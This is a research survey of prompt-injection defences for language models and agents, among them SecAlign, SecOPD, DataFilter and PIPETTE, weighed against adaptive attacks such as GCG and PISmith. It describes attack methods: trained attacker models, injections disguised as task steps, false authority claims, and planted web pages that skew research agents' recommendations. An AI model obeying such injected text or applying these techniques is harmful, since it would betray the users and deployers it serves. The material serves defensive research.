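As of early 2026, GPT-5 was both safer and more capable than the open model at calling tools. Gemini 3 Pro completed more tasks but was slightly less secure on AgentDojo. GPT-5 did much worse on SEP, where 57.5% of attacks succeeded against it at its high reasoning setting. SEP's injections are mostly harmless questions, so OpenAI may have put less effort into resisting them. The case for openness still holds even though the open model no longer ranks first, because it depends on what researchers can learn from a model, and they cannot find out from GPT-5 why its two results differ so much.

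### How far the new tests answer the critique

Chen and colleagues have a good answer to Jia and colleagues on utility. Chen's team reports scores on standard tests with known answers, and most barely change. The team also measured how much utility each model loses when a developer puts untrusted text in the protected channel instead of the user's message. Gemini 2.5 Flash's win rate on AlpacaEval2 fell from 69.0% to 44.6%, while Meta-SecAlign-70B's went from 44.2% to 44.7%. GPT-5 lost only 1.4 points, so a separate input role is evidently not the only way to avoid a large loss.

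The answer on security is much weaker, because the training stops most simple attacks but not an attacker who can search for a better one. A basic adaptive attack succeeded 0.5% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 6.4% on SEP, no better than the static attacks. But GCG succeeded 47.3% of the time against the 70B model, and a later attack, PISmith, reached 94.0% against Meta SecAlign.

The adaptive tests also cast doubt on one of the model's selling points, a setting that lets developers trade security for utility. SecAlign++ leaves Llama's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, a method called LoRA. For one layer of the model, the result is

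$$
W_{\text{LoRA}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA
$$

where $W$ holds the original weights, $B$ and $A$ are the small trained matrices, $r$ is their rank, which limits their size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is the undefended Llama, and at 8 it is the full Meta SecAlign. Developers can choose any value in between without retraining.

When $\alpha$ is halved to 4, static attacks on AlpacaFarm succeed only 4.8% of the time, but the basic adaptive attack succeeds 59.1% of the time, and 80.5% on SEP. MMLU improves by only 0.1 points, and AgentDojo utility falls by about three. On these figures, there is little reason to use less than full strength.

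### Defences that leave the main model unchanged

Chen has also worked on protection that does not require a new version of the model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds five new tokens to the vocabulary and optimises only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers, using StruQ's loss. A developer places the tokens before the input when security matters and leaves them out otherwise. Without them, the model behaves exactly as before. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, static attacks on the TaskTracker benchmark succeeded 0.24% of the time on average, about as rarely as after full defensive training. GCG's average success rate fell from 95.2% to 48.8%. The protection varied by model, and Qwen2.5-7B still followed 15.8% of the injections on InjecAgent. The model's provider also has to optimise and release the tokens.

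DataFilter doesn't require the model provider to do anything. Wang and colleagues trained a separate 8B model to read the user's request and the fetched data, then copy out the data without any injected instructions. The main model receives only the cleaned version of the data. The filter needs the request because some commands in data are legitimate, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. An early version that did not receive the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it also deleted harmless instructions that the agent needed. The final version reduced average attack success from over 40% to about 2% across several benchmarks and lowered utility by about one point.

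Wang and colleagues justify the filter partly by saying that no major provider offers a secure model, because companies competing on benchmark scores will not give up performance. GPT-5's tool-use results suggest that this claim is too strong, although its SEP score partly supports it. The filter did badly against a frontier LLM that had full knowledge of the defence and repeatedly rewrote the injections. These attacks succeeded 83% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 100% without a defence. Some of the successful injections were disguised as a necessary step in the user's own task, so the filter left them in.

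## Late 2025 to 2026: adaptive attacks and the move to word-by-word training

GCG, the most effective attack that Chen's group ran on Meta SecAlign, needs access to the model's internals. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead trained one LLM to write injections against another, with only the target's replies to learn from.

PISmith's attacker was a small model trained on 100 question-answering examples. Yin and colleagues tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had not been trained on. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a single injection succeeded 87% of the time on average, and at least one of ten succeeded in almost every case. Fixed templates averaged 7% at best, and methods that search for a new injection in each case averaged 11% to 21%. On the tool-calling benchmark InjecAgent, PISmith succeeded on 99% of single tries, while templates reached 1%. The resistance that the 8B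 model gained from generic training examples carried over to tool use, but only against attackers that did not adapt.

Commercial models had the same weakness. Template attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo. PISmith succeeded on 24% of single tries, and on 52% after training on more varied tasks. Yin and colleagues also tested seven defences, including DataFilter, around an unprotected model. None both resisted PISmith and preserved the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks.

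In February 2026, Chen and colleagues conceded that the threat is far from solved, citing their own GCG results and attacks by others. These included two from 2025, Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* and Pandya and colleagues' *May I Have Your Attention?*, an attack on fine-tuned defences. According to Yin and colleagues, the work by Nasr's team showed that defences with near-zero reported attack success can fail badly, or completely, once an attacker tailors the attack to them. Chen's group had argued for developing attacks and defences together, and some of the same researchers were now working on both. Nicholas Carlini and Chawin Sitawarin, two members of Nasr's team, had developed DefensiveTokens with Chen. Three SecAlign co-authors also helped to build RL-Hammer, a forerunner of PISmith that succeeded on 48% of single tries against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

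### One score for a whole answer

In SecOPD, which appeared in August 2026, Peng and colleagues blame the failure of the earlier training on its feedback. SecAlign's preference training labels one complete answer as desired and another as undesired, but a successful injection often produces one answer with both desired and undesired parts.

In one of their examples, the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the data contain an instruction to append a sentence saying that winter comes after autumn. A model trained with the Meta SecAlign recipe explains biodiversity well and then appends the sentence. That answer is neither the desired response nor the undesired one, and a single label for the whole answer cannot mark only the last sentence as wrong.

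Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. Peng and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as a baseline. GRPO samples several answers to the same input, gives each a reward $r$, and computes an advantage

$$
A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}
$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In this baseline, another LLM judged whether each answer had followed the injection. Every token in an answer received the same advantage, so the sound explanation of biodiversity shared the penalty for the sentence about winter.

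### How SecOPD scores each token

SecOPD stands for Secure On-Policy Distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher, and "on-policy" means that the student learns from answers it has written. SecOPD's teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training. The teacher has no special resistance to injections, but its input never contains one.

Each training step works as follows:

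1. Take an ordinary instruction with its data, and make a second version with an injection in the data.
2. Let the student answer the injected version.
3. Go through the answer token by token and compute how likely the student was to write each token.
4. Give the teacher the clean version and the same answer so far, and compute how likely it would have been to write that token.
5. Make the token more likely if the teacher gave it the higher probability, and less likely if the student did.

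The advantage of token $t$ is

$$
A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid p_c, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid p_a, z_{<t})
$$

where:

- $z_t$ is the token and $z_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point;
- $p_c$ is the clean input and $p_a$ the injected one;
- $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities from the teacher and the student.

In an invented example, the student finishes explaining biodiversity and then writes "The season". The student's input includes the injection, so it gives "season" a log-probability of −0.1, or a probability of about 90%. The teacher's input contains only a question about biodiversity, so it gives the word a log-probability of −9, or about 1 in 8,000. The advantage is −9 − (−0.1) = −8.9, which penalizes the word heavily. A word in the explanation might get −0.4 from the teacher and −0.5 from the student, for an advantage of +0.1.

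The formula also implies that the penalty varies from word to word within the injected sentence. Once the answer reads "The season that comes after autumn is", the teacher also gives "winter" a high probability, so the student's penalty for that word is very small. Most of the penalty falls where the answer turns towards the attacker's request.

SecOPD needs no outside judge or prewritten answers. It corrects whatever the student model writes, including the reasoning before the answer, whereas Meta SecAlign was trained on fixed pairs of answers.

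### Results on Qwen3.6-27B

Peng and colleagues trained three defended versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on about 19,000 examples from the dataset behind Meta SecAlign. They also trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version and the original model. Each attacker had ten tries at each of 1,024 cases from SEP. The AgentDojo attack was static. Average utility covers seven benchmarks without attacks.

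| | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, static attacks | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| SEP, PISmith | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| AgentDojo, utility | 92.8% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Average utility | 88.1% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.1% |

The drop from 94.0% to 9.0% is by far the largest improvement against an adaptive attack in Chen's work. It fits the explanation about feedback but doesn't prove it. The closest comparison is the GRPO model, which also learned from its own answers, but its training differed in other ways, including the outside judge and a larger share of completion attacks.

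The 9.0% figure also depends on how well the attackers were trained. Each trained on only 100 examples, and Yin and colleagues more than doubled their attack's success against GPT-5-nano by adding training tasks. A better-trained attacker might well succeed more often against SecOPD too.

SecOPD's results on agents are less impressive. On AgentDojo, 4.7% of attacks succeeded, or about 45 out of 949, compared with about 52 for Meta SecAlign. More than half of the 949 attacks were in an office-work suite, where SecOPD stopped nearly all of them. In the Slack suite, 24.8% succeeded. Only 3.8% succeeded there against GRPO, but it lost about ten points of utility across AgentDojo.

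Average utility also leaves out how well the agent performs during an attack. With injections present, the SecOPD agent completed 79.8% of its users' AgentDojo tasks, compared with 90.7% for Meta SecAlign. In the Slack suite, the SecOPD agent completed 50.5%, compared with 72.4% for the undefended model. An attacker who cannot take over the agent may still stop it from completing the user's task.

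### What other groups found

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, independently tested SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign-8B on 40 AgentDojo cases, using two adaptive attacks that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times. They chose cases in which simple attacks had already beaten a small unprotected model, according to Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a November report on the study for Help Net Security. The rates therefore reflect known weak spots and reveal little about performance on an average task.

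| Model and defence | Tree search (TAP) | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's own training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

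SecOPD stopped more than half of the attacks that worked on the undefended Qwen model. The small Llama model was hard to hijack even without a defence, so Meta SecAlign's lower attack success rates don't show that it is the safer defence. Under the genetic search, Meta SecAlign reduced the number of successful attacks from seven in 40 to five. He and colleagues also found a larger loss of utility from SecOPD than Peng's team had. In their test, Qwen completed 84.5% of clean AgentDojo tasks with SecOPD and 93.8% without it.

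PIPETTE is He and colleagues' own defence, and it was trained on agent tasks, whereas SecOPD was trained only on short generic exercises. Even so, its results support Chen's broader view that training can make models much more secure. PIPETTE also builds on SecOPD's scoring of individual tokens, and it trains on injections from an automated attacker, an idea that the SecAlign paper had set aside because it required too much computation.

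Collecting more attacks was not enough alone to improve the defense. PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the training tasks against one small model, and RL-Hammer's succeeded on 33%. After reinforcement learning on each collection, new attacks succeeded in the worst case 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's. Chen and his colleagues suspect that both tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding new tricks.

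#### Dropping text that the user needs

A low attack success rate can also hide a failure that Chen's group had considered when testing SecAlign, which is that the model may skip instructions the user wants processed as text. If the model leaves a sentence out of a translation because it reads like a command, a standard security test counts that as a successful defense.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark called SecFid to detect this. They tested both Meta SecAlign models and DefensiveTokens, but not SecOPD. Meta SecAlign avoided obeying the planted text in 99.3% of cases, but the 8B model dropped the text in 26.1% and the 70B model in 29.0%. DefensiveTokens dropped it in more than half of cases.

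The undefended 70B model dropped only 3.5%, but it obeyed 52.2% of the injections. With Meta SecAlign, the model correctly treated the text as data in 70.1% of cases, up from 57.1%. The training therefore improved the model's handling of such text overall but added a new kind of error.

More training can correct much of that error. Hermon and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign-8B further to prefer processing the text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which were not part of this training, the share of dropped text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model obeyed less than 1% of the injections.

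SecOPD could be more prone to this failure. Its teacher answers as if the injected text did not exist, so in a translation task the training would reward the model for leaving that text out. Peng and colleagues' utility tests use clean inputs, so they would not reveal the problem.

#### Long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in tasks with documents thousands of tokens long, including manuscript review and résumé screening, which Chen gives as examples of the threat. Meta-SecAlign-8B was the only one of Chen's models tested. The attack was a fixed message that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers. It succeeded every time on manuscripts and résumés, 71% of the time on code reviews and 40% of the time on email summaries.

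The same model scores close to zero on short benchmarks. Length probably explains part of the gap, since Liu and colleagues found in controlled tests that adding harmless text affects attack success. But the false claim of authority is also more persuasive than most templates, and the main results do not separate the two effects. The authors warn against extending the finding to the 70B model. The same kind of message also succeeded 61% of the time against a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

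### Whether to rely on the model

Peng and colleagues say their result challenges the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure". Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) instead proposes CaMeL, a system-level defence that limits what can happen if an injection fools the model.

In the design He and colleagues describe, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in code. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted data. If the plan is fixed in advance, no text in the data can add a tool call to it. SecOPD, by contrast, can only make an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of agents can profit from even a low success rate.

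CaMeL also has drawbacks. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, it reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 44.5% to 37.1%. This was partly because many tasks require an agent to decide its next step from what it has just read. A fixed plan also does little to protect the reviewer who wants a summary of a manuscript, because an attack can produce false praise without a forbidden tool call, so that reviewer depends mainly on the model's own resistance to injection.

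Hermon and colleagues give another reason why the model cannot settle the matter alone. When a passage might be an attack, the choice between keeping and dropping it depends on what each mistake would cost. Dropping it is the better choice when the probability of an attack exceeds

$$
\tau^* = \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}
$$

where $C_{\text{fid}}$ is the cost of losing legitimate text and $C_{\text{sec}}$ is the cost of obeying an attacker. If obeying would be 99 times as costly, as it might be for an agent that makes payments, the threshold is 1%. For a translator with the opposite costs, it is 99%. Only the people deploying the system know these costs.

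Some attacks manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted web pages that introduced a made-up measure of quality. Research agents adopted the measure, and the attacker's product was the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Ordinary prompt injection had almost no effect in the same experiment. Training a model to disregard commands in data does not address this kind of manipulation, because the agent is correctly using the data as information.

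In practice, the two sides are closer than the claim about relying on the model suggests. Peng and colleagues write that "no defense should be treated as complete protection" and advise developers to keep input filters, limits on actions, monitoring and least-privilege access, which gives an agent only the tools its task requires. Their results show that training can achieve much more than earlier defences suggested, but a 9.0% attack success rate over ten tries is too high for an agent whose mistakes are expensive and hard to undo.

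### Limits and unsolved problems

Like Chen's earlier defences, SecOPD relies on the application to label the trusted and untrusted parts of the input in advance. Peng and colleagues say the method cannot protect agents that have to work out from context which instructions to trust. An assistant told to "do what Anna's email asks" may face this problem, since the email is both outside data and the source of the task.

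The training also teaches the model to reason as if there were no injection, so its reasoning never mentions one. That could weaken monitoring, because a detector that reads the reasoning for signs of an attack would find none. Peng and colleagues leave it to future work to build models that notice and report injections. They also expect that stronger attacks may break SecOPD, especially as attackers get better models.

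Neither Meta SecAlign nor SecOPD trains on images, which is another gap. In the Meta SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues list visual injections as future work and note that vision models have traditionally been easier to manipulate than text models. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but can change text only by whole tokens. The gap is pressing for agents that browse the web, because many of them work from screenshots.
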